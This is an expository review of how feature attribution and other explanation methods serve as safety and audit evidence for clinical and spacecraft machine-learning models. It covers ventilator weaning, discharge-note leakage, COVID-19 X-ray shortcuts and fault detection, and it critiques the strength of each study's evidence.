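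Evidence from hospitals is more modest. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (2021) tracked the SHAP values of a model that predicted which emergency patients would need admission. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the model's AUC fell from 0.856 to 0.83, and the SHAP values helped the researchers describe how the patients had changed. Because the researchers attributed the model's predictions rather than its errors, the values could show which inputs had shifted in importance but not which had made the model less accurate.

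Loss attribution has not become a standard part of clinical monitoring. The earlier monitoring methods described in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) mostly track images, metadata and predictions, and the paper found only a few recent reports of monitoring in live use. The SHAP software library includes a function for drawing monitoring plots. Its documentation notes that users often give the function loss attributions, but still labels it preliminary.

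*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (2024) describes a compromise, a tool called Control Tower that needs no outcomes or new attributions. It compares each input's data from the last two weeks with the training data and lists the input's importance to the original model beside the result, so that staff can deal first with changes in the inputs that matter most. However, the importance scores date from training, so an input such as atrial fibrillation would keep its original rank even after it began to make the predictions worse.

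## Attribution as safety evidence for weaning patients from ventilators

The operating-room researchers attributed a model's errors as if the model were already in service, but attributions can also be part of the evidence a hospital considers when deciding whether to use a model. A group led from the University of York worked through such a case for a model that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator.

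A patient who cannot breathe unaided has a tube in the windpipe, connected to a ventilator. Clinicians call withdrawing this support weaning and removing the tube extubation. Patients extubated too early may need the tube back, sometimes urgently, while waiting too long adds discomfort and raises the risk of complications such as pneumonia. Weaning can take up to half of a patient's time in intensive care, according to an abstract by Lombardi and colleagues in *Proceedings of Reanimation 2023, the French Intensive Care Society International Congress* (2023). Hospitals have no agreed protocol for weaning. The last step is often a spontaneous breathing trial, in which the patient breathes with little or no help for at least half an hour.

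### The model and its data

*Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jia, Kaul et al., 2021) describes a neural network trained to predict, every hour, whether a patient would be ready for extubation within the next hour. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid et al., 2022) uses this case to work out how explanations can support a safety argument.

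The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The network has 25 inputs, including age, heart rate, blood gases, level of sedation and ventilator settings. Its output is between 0 and 1, and a value above 0.5 means the patient should stay on the ventilator.

The researchers selected 2,299 of 8,860 admissions. They left out 1,532 patients who were not adults or did not survive to discharge, 4,643 with missing or erroneous values, and 137 who had spent less than eight hours on the ventilator. They also left out 249 whose extubation had failed, meaning they needed the tube again within 48 hours. The researchers trained the network on 1,839 of the remaining admissions. On the 231 kept for testing, it was right 86% of the time, with an AUC of 0.94 (0.923 in the 2022 paper).

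Extubation failure is the main harm that a premature prediction could cause, but the 2021 test set contained no patients whose extubation had failed. There was a reason to exclude these patients from training, since their records may label a premature extubation as correctly timed. They would still have been useful for testing. An auditor could run the network on the hours before each of the 249 failed extubations and count how often it predicted that the patient was ready. Not every failure means that the decision was wrong, but a high count would be a warning. Neither paper reports this test.

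The test may also have been easier than real use. When an hourly value was missing, the researchers filled in the previous one or, if there was none, a later one, which would not yet exist at the bedside.

### Tracing a wrong prediction to the training data

The researchers used three explanation methods: influence functions to examine the training data, DeepLIFT to score the inputs, and DiCE to generate altered versions of a patient's data. They did not use SHAP or LIME.

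An influence function estimates how the loss on one test case would change if one training case counted slightly more:

$$I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is the training case, $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the direction in which the training case pulls the parameters, converts it into an actual shift, and gives that shift's effect on the test loss. A positive result means the training case makes this prediction worse.

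Jia and colleagues used the method to decide whether to train on patients whose extubation had failed. They trained one network with these patients and one without, and the accuracy hardly differed. They then randomly picked one test patient for whom the two networks gave different predictions. This patient needed to stay on the ventilator, but the network trained with the failures predicted that the patient was ready to come off it. Three of the 15 most harmful training cases for that prediction were extubation failures, and more of the most influential failures were harmful than helpful. The researchers therefore excluded extubation failures from the training data.

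The exclusion makes clinical sense, but the evidence for it comes from a single patient. The paper does not report how many disagreements there were, or in how many of them the network trained with the failures was right.

### Which inputs ranked high

DeepLIFT is an attribution method for neural networks that needs access to their internals. It compares the activation of each neuron with its activation for a reference input, then passes the differences back to the inputs. As their reference, Jia and colleagues took the lowest recorded value of every input. They had rescaled the inputs to run from 0 to 1, so the reference was a row of zeros, and the score of an input was its value multiplied by a modified slope:

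$$\phi_i=x_i\,m_i$$

The five inputs with the highest average scores over the dataset were the sedation score, the share of oxygen in the inhaled gas, the ventilator mode, the peak pressure during a breath, and the pressure that the ventilator keeps in the airways between breaths (PEEP). Age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero. The researchers compared the ranking with a published weaning checklist, which includes being cooperative and free of pain, consulted clinicians, and concluded that the ranking matched clinical expectations. In the 2022 paper, they don't say how many clinicians took part or whether the clinicians were independent of the project, and they report no comparison with the ranking of a deliberately faulty model.

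The low scores for ethnicity and gender are too weak to prove that the network did not rely on them, although the researchers also took them as proof in 2021. An input at its lowest value always scores zero, so if the data coded women as 0 and men as 1, every woman would get a gender score of zero whatever the network did with the input. The published scores are also averages of positive and negative values, so opposite effects in different patients can cancel. Even a network that ignores ethnicity can make more mistakes in one ethnic group than in another.

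The reference input is itself a problem. It describes a patient with the lowest blood pressure, the lowest oxygen saturation and the deepest sedation on record, yet the network's output is 0.13, which means ready for extubation. Its low ventilator settings do suggest readiness, and the network never trained on such a combination of values. But if a software fault set every input to its minimum value, the network would recommend extubation.

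### Altered patients with the opposite prediction

A counterfactual example is a copy of a case with some inputs changed so that the model's output switches. Jia and colleagues generated three for a 78-year-old woman for whom the model's output was 0.93. They kept inputs that nobody can change, such as her age, fixed.

| Input | Patient | Example A | Example B | Example C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEEP | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
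| Breathing trial | No result | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Ventilator mode | Original | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Inhaled oxygen | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Other inputs changed | – | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Output | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

The researchers meant the examples as evidence of robustness, the property that small changes in the inputs do not flip the output. They counted at least five changes in each example and concluded that the network was robust for this patient. They added that one patient is not enough to show robustness in general.

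Even for this patient, five is only the smallest number of changes among three examples, and fewer might be enough. All three examples share the lower PEEP, the successful breathing trial and the new ventilator mode. The two remaining changes in Example C are slight, with oxygen saturation falling from 98% to 96% and breath volume rising from 541 to 560. Some of the changes barely affect the output. When the researchers undid one of those in Example B in their earlier paper, the output moved only from 0.168 to 0.169. An auditor should undo every change, alone and in combination, before counting them.

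The researchers also suggested that counterfactuals could draw a clinician's attention to what is preventing a patient's extubation. These counterfactuals need careful interpretation because some inputs are ventilator settings. Turning down the PEEP changes the network's input immediately, but the patient's lungs may be no better.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulation requires one for nuclear energy, as *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) notes. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence.

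A claim is a statement that is either true or false, for example that a pump-fault detector raises the alarm within a minute of a bearing failure. The evidence might be test results from 200 damaged bearings. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, here that the 200 bearings resemble the ones in the plant. A reviewer can accept the test results and still reject the claim if the plant uses bearings of another make.

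Safety engineers break a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly. Jia and colleagues drew the result as a tree, with a mark for unfinished branches. The top claim is that the network meets its safety requirement, "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". The table lists the main claims under the top claim.

| Claim | Evidence offered | State of the argument |
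|---|---|---|
| The data are complete, accurate, balanced and relevant | None in this argument | Undeveloped |
| The choice of algorithm weighed performance against explainability | AUC of six types of model | Supported |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence functions | Partly developed |
| The software is correct and gives repeatable results | None in this argument | Undeveloped |
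| The model performs well | AUC | Supported |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Partly developed |
| The model relies on clinically valid associations | DeepLIFT ranking, literature, clinicians' opinion | Supported |

The attribution results supported only the claim in the last row, and only in combination with the medical literature and input from the clinicians, because scores do not show which inputs ought to matter. The researchers grouped clinical association and robustness under a claim of clinical validation, alongside performance and technical correctness.

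Nothing in the tree measures timing. The AUC shows how well the network separates hours when patients were ready from hours when they were not. Neither paper reports how many hours too early or too late the network first classified a patient as ready, or how large a timing error would be acceptable.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) leaves specifying that limit to the wider system's safety case. AMLAS, which Jia and Habli helped write, is a York method for building a learned component's safety argument alongside its development. The argument's top claim is that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in a defined environment. It doesn't cover whether those requirements are the right ones, so a flawless argument about the network could still rest on a bad requirement. For the ventilator, a hospital would first have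 to settle how early is too early, what staff do with a prediction and what happens when a data feed fails.

AMLAS also supplies argument patterns, which are reusable pieces of argument that engineers fill in for a particular system. Lee and colleagues review patterns for data quality, training and monitoring, as well as patterns whose top claim is an ethical principle such as transparency. The ventilator argument repeats a simple pattern of its own for both DeepLIFT and the counterfactuals, with one claim that the method was a reasonable choice and another about what its results show. A reviewer can therefore object to the all-zero reference without disputing the medical literature.

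### From a sensible ranking to a safe model

A sensible ranking is weak evidence of safety because it leaves out most of what determines the output, including thresholds. Oxygen could rank second both for a network that classifies patients as ready at 40% inhaled oxygen and for one that does so at 80%. In Examples A and C above, the output switches to "ready" while the patient is still on 100% oxygen. Clinicians would normally want the patient to manage on far less before they removed the tube. The examples are artificial, and a patient on pure oxygen would be unlikely to pass a breathing trial, but they show that the network can make a questionable prediction even when oxygen is its second most important input.

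The direction of an effect can be wrong over part of an input's range. On the sedation scale, negative values mean sedated, 0 means alert and calm, and positive values mean agitated. In the 2021 scores, higher values favour extubation, which is right for a sedated patient who is waking up. If the network extended that trend, it would rate a violently agitated patient as readier for extubation than a calm one. The average would not reveal this if few patients in the data were agitated.

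Averages can hide a network's errors on small groups of patients. Suppose that 2% of patients have a muscle disease and the network is wrong about half of them. These errors lower its overall accuracy by at most one percentage point and may not change the ranking of inputs. A test set of 231 admissions would include about five of these patients.

A ranking can even look sensible because the network has copied the clinicians. Its training data record when staff removed the tube, not the earliest hour they safely could have. If the Boston hospital tended to extubate late, a network that imitates it will be late too, relying on the same clinically sensible factors. *Limitations of Retrospective Machine Learning Models for Predicting Tracheostomy After Cardiac Surgery* similarly argues that models predicting whether a patient will need a surgical airway are likely to fail at other hospitals,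 because that outcome depends partly on hospital habits and individual judgement.

A ranking is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. Suppose clinicians would accept the rankings of 95% of safe models and 70% of unsafe ones. A reviewer who starts 50% confident that a model is safe should be about 58% confident if clinicians accept its ranking, but only about 14% if they reject it. The real percentages are unknown, and auditors could estimate them only by testing models with planted faults.

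Jia and colleagues do not claim that their explanations establish safety. They accept the objection that explanation methods describe what a model does without justifying it, and they leave the justification to clinical judgement. They state that their evidence is not enough to deploy the network and that clinical trials will often be necessary. No hospital had used the network when they published. Liu et al. (2022) put a different weaning model into an intensive care unit as a dashboard, and the respiratory staff rated it highly.

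### The case for an interpretable model

Some researchers would avoid the problem by not using a network that needs explaining. Jia and colleagues discuss the best-known version of this argument, which Cynthia Rudin published in 2019. Rudin argues that an explanation produced after the fact must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model completely, people could use the explanation instead. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models that people can read directly, such as short decision trees.

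An interpretable model would remove some of the uncertainty left by the ranking. In a plain logistic regression, each input has one weight, so a clinician can see which way it pushes the output and work out how much extra oxygen would cancel out the effect of a successful breathing trial on that output. The weights would not reveal errors on small groups of patients or a bias toward late extubation learned from the data. Interpretable models can also become hard to read when they have many inputs.

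Jia and colleagues agree that an interpretable model is preferable when it performs about as well. But they argue that performance also matters for safety, and that the network did much better here, with an AUC of 0.923 against 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. A less accurate model could harm more patients even if it is easier to understand.

This reply is sound in principle, but the figures may exaggerate the gap. In the 2021 paper, every competing model's AUC is within one percentage point of its recall, the share of cases in a class that the model finds. The two match when AUC is calculated from yes-or-no predictions instead of the underlying scores and recall is averaged over the two classes. Calculating AUC from predictions usually lowers it. The network's AUC is eight points above its recall, so it probably came from the scores. In accuracy, the network's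 86% was close to the 82% of logistic regression and slightly below the 87% of a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that is also hard to interpret.

The 2022 paper gives new figures for the competing models, and some differ widely from the old ones. The AUC of the support vector machine, for example, rose from 0.61 to 0.826. The comparison also omits generalised additive models, which the researchers list as interpretable. These models add up a separate curve for each input, so they can represent thresholds that a plain logistic regression cannot. The decision to use the network depends on the claim that it outperforms interpretable methods, and that claim remains unsettled until someone repeats the comparison with the same AUC calculation for every model.

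### Explanations in the English health service's safety documents

England already has safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. They require a hazard log, which records each known hazard with its controls and evidence, and a clinical safety case, which sets out the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standards do not specify what evidence either document should include about how a learned component uses its inputs.

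Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes to fill this gap without creating new documents. The framework has five checkpoints:

1. When identifying hazards, the team looks for unexpected or missing dependencies with averaged SHAP values or permutation importance, and enters them in the hazard log.
2. During validation, it checks explanations of individual predictions against clinical reasoning.
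3. In the clinical evaluation, clinicians test whether they can understand and use the explanations.
4. Before release, the clinical safety case brings the findings together and links them to the controls for each hazard.
5. After release, the team monitors whether the importance of the inputs drifts.

Gigiu illustrates this with a simulated warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Averaged SHAP values showed that the model gave too much weight to age and white blood cell count, and too little to breathing rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The team in the example logged this as a hazard because the model might miss patients with unusual symptoms. After the team added data and retrained the model, the SHAP values looked more balanced.

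The hazard entry is a good use of attribution because it turns an odd ranking into a specific danger that someone has to investigate. The evidence that retraining removed the danger is weaker. The example reports better-balanced attributions and explanations that fit clinical expectations, but not the number of missed sepsis cases before and after retraining. A team that retrains until the ranking looks right can end up with a model that misses just as many patients. To close the hazard, the team would need to test the new model on patients with unusual symptoms.

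Gigiu says explanations should support performance, bias and safety tests, not replace them, and recommends reporting how stable the explanations are. The proposal is a preprint by one independent researcher, and as of November 2025 nobody had tested it in a live NHS setting. Gigiu suggests piloting it in the AI Airlock, a British programme for trying out medical AI under regulatory supervision, and plans to build a working prototype to fill the safety documents with real results.

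## Finding inputs that give away the answer in a hospital discharge model

Clinicians can approve a model's ranking of inputs even though the model could never work in a hospital. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, using only the diagnosis codes from the same stay. A logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.976, higher than those of published models that used far more of each patient's record. Cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the codes with the largest weights, which makes medical sense. But hospitals finalise these codes only after the patient has left or died, so nobody could use them to predict the death.

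This is leakage, in which an input reveals the outcome in the training data but will be absent or meaningless in real use. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC, the family of databases that also supplied the ventilator data. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome of the current stay, 37 used that stay's diagnosis codes as inputs, although the databases' documentation warns against it.

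Leakage can also come from how researchers assemble their cases. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes sepsis models whose records end at onset for patients who had sepsis but cover the whole stay for everyone else. Events that usually happen shortly before discharge then reveal that a patient never had sepsis.

A shortcut is a clue that predicts the outcome only in the data at hand. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the example of chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so a model that relies on drains finds patients who have already been diagnosed and misses those who still need a diagnosis.

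Leakage and shortcuts overlap, but an auditor checks for leakage by finding out when and how the hospital records an input, and for a shortcut by testing the model on cases where the clue and the outcome no longer go together. Attribution can show which inputs to investigate first.

### Masking the words that predict discharge

In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) audited a model that predicts whether a patient will go home the day after spine surgery, looking for words that give away the answer. They scored the words in clinical notes with SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs. The data covered 1,956 planned operations at one American academic hospital. The patient went home the next day in 438 cases and stayed longer in the other 1,518.

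The procedure has four steps:

1. Train BioClinicalBERT, a language model that has already learned from clinical text, on the notes as they stand. This first model serves only to expose suspicious words.
2. Score the words with SHAP, using the training notes only, and average the absolute scores over those notes.
3. Flag every word that is in the "top quantile" of average scores and also matches a preset list of discharge terms, such as "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow".
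4. Replace the flagged words in the training notes with a placeholder and retrain the model with the same settings.

The paper gives no number for the top quantile, so another team could not reproduce the threshold. It also doesn't report how many words the procedure flagged.

One of its examples is the note "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled". The procedure replaces only "tomorrow" with the placeholder. "Home" is also on the list and may have stayed because it scored below the threshold, but the paper doesn't explain this. The retrained model therefore still receives the information that the patient is likely to go home if the pain is under control. It could easily predict the missing word, because models of this type learn language largely by filling in hidden words.

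The researchers masked only the training notes. In testing, both models read the original text, including "tomorrow".

| Measure on the test notes | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Recall | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

Precision is the share of predicted next-day discharges that were correct. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient was discharged the next day and 0 if not. The score improves when the model is better calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of the patients given a 70% chance of going home do so.

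For every 100 patients who went home the next day, the first model found 68 and raised about 43 false alarms, while the retrained model found 57 and raised about 29. Cho and colleagues describe the retrained model as more conservative and better calibrated, and take this as a sign that it relies less on the discharge words.

The figures are weak evidence for that conclusion because a hospital could improve them without changing which words the first model relies on. Raising the model's decision threshold could reduce false alarms, and rescaling its probabilities could correct overconfidence. The paper reports that discharge terms received much lower SHAP scores after retraining, which is more direct evidence, but it gives no numbers.

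The placeholder could also explain the cautious predictions. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that it could itself become a signal. If discharge words appear mostly in the notes of patients who go home the next day, so will the placeholder, and the model can learn to treat it as a sign of discharge. The test notes contain no placeholders, so the model would give lower probabilities of discharge without that sign.

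The fall in AUC could also be due to chance. The paper gives neither the size of the test set nor any confidence intervals. If the test set held a fifth of the cases, it would include about 88 next-day discharges, and an AUC of 0.88 would have a margin of error of about ±0.05. The uncertainty in the difference between the models is probably smaller, because both use the same notes, but a fall of 0.03 would still be hard to distinguish from chance.

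A better test would run both models on the test notes twice, once as written and once without the flagged words. If the audit had worked, removing the words would change the first model's predictions much more than the second's.

### What attribution adds to the word list

The procedure masks a word only if it is on the preset list, so attribution can shorten the list but never extend it. Suppose the notes of patients about to leave often contain "prescription sent to pharmacy". The first model might rely heavily on "pharmacy", and SHAP might give the word a high score, but the procedure would leave it in place unless someone had already listed it.

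The scores are still useful for deciding which listed words to keep. Some of these words have uses unrelated to when the patient will leave, such as "home" in "continue home medications" or "dc" meaning "discontinue". A word that rarely affects the prediction can stay in the notes. However, the procedure averages scores over all the notes, so it can't separate the different uses of one word. If it flags "discharge", it will presumably also mask the word where it describes fluid leaking from a wound.

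A plain text search can find some of these inputs. *Note2Narr*, which expands counsellors' brief notes into longer narratives for training, checked those narratives for phrases that revealed a student's diagnosis. The search found wording such as "diagnosed with" in the records of 47 of 224 students. The researchers then masked such cues and measured the effect on the predictions, without using attribution.

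To find out whether SHAP improves on a search, Cho and colleagues would have to compare their procedure with masking the whole list. They would also have to compare it with masking an equal number of random words, a comparison they list as missing. If random masking made the predictions just as cautious, the choice of words would not explain the change.

Attribution would be more useful if the auditor first read the highest-scoring words without a list of known giveaways. Clinicians could then judge whether an unexpected word such as "pharmacy" gives away the discharge. The list would still help as a later check.

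### Clues that remain after masking

Masking individual words leaves paraphrases untouched. "Ready to leave once she has managed the stairs" contains none of the four example terms the paper gives from its list, but it carries much the same information as "likely home tomorrow". Cho and colleagues accept that a model may infer the missing words from their context, and claim only that masking weakens the leak. After retraining, the SHAP scores shifted towards descriptions of the patient's condition and the progress of care, which could be real signs of recovery or paraphrases of the discharge plan.

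Shapley values can make this problem worse. If "home" and "tomorrow" nearly always appear together, the credit may be split between them, leaving one or both below the threshold. Once "tomorrow" is masked, the retrained model can rely on "home" instead. An auditor should therefore group related phrases before scoring them and repeat the scoring after every round of masking.

The notes may also leak the answer in a way that no list of discharge words would catch. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, according to the methods section, they removed notes written on the day before discharge or later. Under that rule, a patient who went home on the fifth day after surgery would keep notes from the day of surgery and the next three days. A note that mentions the second day after surgery would prove that the patient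 had not gone home on the first. According to another part of the paper, the model used only notes from the day of surgery, which would rule out this leak. Anyone reusing the method should apply the same cut-off time to all patients, because a hospital doesn't know the length of a stay in advance.

### Whether a clinician's forecast is leakage

A surgeon who writes "likely home tomorrow" on the day of the operation is making a forecast. If the hospital runs the model that evening, the note will already be in the record, so the forecast is neither absent nor meaningless in real use and, by the definition above, isn't leakage. It would be leakage if the hospital ran the model before the surgeon wrote the note, or if someone added the sentence later and the note kept its original time. To rule this out, Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the record system stored each item.

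*A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that developers should consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of predictions, in addition to checking whether an input comes from the future. For the discharge model, the choice of inputs depends largely on who will use the prediction. If a bed manager wants to know how many beds will be free tomorrow, masking the surgeon's forecast would discard good evidence. But a surgeon would learn nothing from a model that repeats their own note.

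Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, measured how well a model can predict patient outcomes by following clinicians' decisions. They trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions, using patients' background information and first-day billing records, which show which tests a doctor ordered but not the results. Their models reached an AUC of 0.89 for death in hospital and 0.82 for a long stay, compared with 0.95 and 0.86 for published models that used full medical records. They concluded that many clinical models may largely be relying on what doctors already suspect, and that a model meant to guide individual decisions should first beat their models' scores.

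The hospital could run a similar check on the discharge model by comparing it with a simple rule that predicts discharge whenever the note forecasts it. If the model did no better than the rule, it would add nothing for the surgeon, although it might still save the bed manager from reading every note.

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't separate leakage from legitimate planning. It also subjects some inputs to too little scrutiny. They trained other models on coded data instead of notes, and the best reached an AUC of 0.95. SHAP showed that these models relied mainly on procedure codes and demographic data, which the researchers considered clinically plausible. But hospitals use procedure codes for billing, and the researchers don't report when staff entered them. Clinical plausibility doesn't rule out leakage, since the diagnosis codes in Ramadan and colleagues'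 mortality model were plausible too.

### Reading a fall in accuracy after an audit

Cho and colleagues interpret the lower AUC as the result of deliberately constraining the model, not as a loss of quality. They may be right, since removing a giveaway should lower the model's score on data that contain it, but losing useful information would lower the score too. If auditors count a fall in AUC as a success and would also welcome a rise, they cannot use AUC to detect a failed audit.

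*Self-Powered IIoT Steam-Trap Condition Monitoring*, a 2026 study of industrial steam valves, acknowledges the same ambiguity. The researchers had labelled each valve's condition using engineering rules, so inputs close to those rules could give away the label. When they removed more of the suspect inputs, reducing the total from 108 to 81, performance fell substantially. They concluded that the removed inputs might have been informative, tied to the labelling rules, or both, and that only independently made labels could show which.

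Discharge dates don't come from such rules, so the discharge model needs a different test. An auditor could collect notes from surgeons who don't write forecasts, or from a ward where forecasts are often wrong, and run the original and retrained models on them. If the audit removed a harmful dependence, the retrained model should do better on these notes, even if it does worse on the original ones. A second hospital where surgeons write "likely home tomorrow" just as often would be a poor test, because the phrase would help predict discharge there too.

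### Chest X-rays and the marks around the lungs

Researchers had combined attribution with tests on outside data several years earlier. In 2020, many teams reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained models the same way to find out what the models had learned.

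The usual training data made shortcuts almost inevitable. The 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, while the 408 images with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, therefore perfectly separated the images with COVID-19 from those without it.

The models did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because they all came from one region. These models also did well on their own data and poorly on the other set. Simpler models had the same problem. Performance also fell when models were tested only against COVID-19 labels that a radiologist had confirmed on the image, so differences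 in labelling were less likely to explain the fall.

The outside test showed that something was wrong, and attribution helped identify it. The researchers used Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference images instead of using one. It produces a map of how much each pixel influenced the prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, as well as the image edges and the diaphragm, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19.

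DeGrave and colleagues tested these suspicions by editing images. When they swapped the side markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without, the model's log odds of COVID-19 for the image without it rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four produced a larger rise. Moving the shoulders in another image to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700. The model was responding to how the patient stood and the technician took the picture.

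Testing a model at another hospital can miss such shortcuts if the same clue works at both hospitals. Patient positioning differed between sick and healthy patients in the Spanish data too, so some of the performance that remained on that data may still have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warned that a good result at another hospital doesn't prove that a model relies on signs of disease.

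### Later audits of medical image models

Better data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether the positive and negative images in COVID-19 datasets differed in sharpness and contrast. It found both differences in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The test covered only those kinds of shortcut.

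Chest drains have been harder to deal with. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier model for detecting collapsed lungs that had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. For MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and reports, Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap, with AUCs of 0.840 and 0.812. MedCLIP may still rely on drains, because the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung came from another model. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five of these patients' images and found drains in three that were labelled as having none.

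*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the narrow word list that limits the discharge audit. It measures how strongly a model's output responds to each of more than 20,000 visual concepts, most of them named by common English words. For a model that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant, "tattoo" was among the concepts that raised the predicted risk. The matching images showed the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy, not tattoos.

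The researchers then added ink marks to pictures of plain skin, and the predicted risk of cancer rose. This happened on darker skin with or without worked examples in the prompt, but on lighter skin only without them. An audit with one prompt could miss a shortcut that appears with another. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it failed in tests with concepts that depended on position in the image, such as left and right. A map of important pixels would suit such concepts better.

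Some models use signs of one disease to predict another. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add a single disease to X-rays that had shown none. This also raised the predicted probability of unrelated diseases in all the existing models tested. Part of the rise may have been correct, because the generator often enlarged the heart too. It did so in 92% of the images meant to show fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other diseases.

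Cooke and colleagues then retrained a model on a mixture of real and edited images. The AUC rose by between 3% and 19% in internal tests, and it improved for five of the six diseases in external tests. The discharge study has no comparable evidence, since masking lowered the model's AUC and nobody tested the model elsewhere. But the retrained X-ray model overcorrected. Each edited image showed only one added disease, and the model tended to underestimate a second disease in patients who had two.

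## Checking attributions against known spacecraft faults

Cho and colleagues could not show that SHAP had found the words their discharge model relied on, because nobody knew in advance which words those were. An auditor can avoid this problem by planting a fault in one part of a system and checking whether the attribution method points to that part. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*, Narayan and Martin ran such a test on a simulated spacecraft.

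The University of Maryland's repository lists the work as a 2026 thesis. Narayan wrote it as an undergraduate, with Martin as adviser. The record shows no journal or conference publication, so independent reviewers have probably not checked the results.

### Three scenarios with known faults

The spacecraft has six thrusters, two for each axis, and three reaction wheels. A reaction wheel is a motor-driven flywheel that turns the spacecraft in one direction by spinning up in the other. A fault makes one wheel, or the two thrusters on one axis, deliver only a fixed fraction of what the control software commands. In one example, the x-axis wheel delivers a quarter of the commanded torque until the fault ends.

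Narayan and Martin simulated three scenarios:

1. **Slewing.** The spacecraft turns from a random orientation to a set one and holds it for a quarter of an orbit against a small, constant disturbance. The fault detector receives up to six inputs, the commanded and applied torque on each axis.
2. **Rendezvous with a fixed start.** The spacecraft begins 100 metres from an inactive target and approaches to within one metre. The detector receives up to 21 inputs, which include position and velocity. Every flight starts from the same place and orientation.
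3. **Rendezvous with a random start.** The task is the same, but each flight starts from a different place and orientation.

For each run, the researchers simulated 15 training flights and one test flight, and trained a random forest to tell faulty moments from healthy ones. They then applied LIME and TreeSHAP to the moments in the test flight when the forest correctly detected a fault, and averaged each method's attributions over those moments. The results for each scenario come from 1,000 faulty test flights.

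They scored the averaged attributions in two ways. The first score is 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked right input. For a wheel fault, the right inputs are the commanded and applied torque on the faulty axis, so if the better-placed of the two ranks second, the score is 1/2.

The second score is cosine similarity, which compares the attributions $a$ with an ideal answer $b$:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

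The score equals 1 if the attributions have the same proportions as the ideal answer and 0 if they give no weight to the right inputs. The ideal answer gives the faulty component twice the weight of its command. A thruster fault involves two faulty thrusters, and the researchers used whichever gave the higher score.

### How often LIME and SHAP found the fault

The table shows how often each method ranked a correct input first or among the top three. The study does not report top-three rates for slewing.

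| Scenario | LIME, first | SHAP, first | LIME, top three | SHAP, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slewing | 45% | 41% | – | – |
| Rendezvous, fixed start | 36% | 49% | 73% | 82% |
| Rendezvous, random start | 27% | 32% | 60% | 64% |

Narayan and Martin describe the explanations as generally of high quality. But with every method and scenario, an engineer who inspected only the top-ranked input would have checked the wrong one in more than half of the flights.

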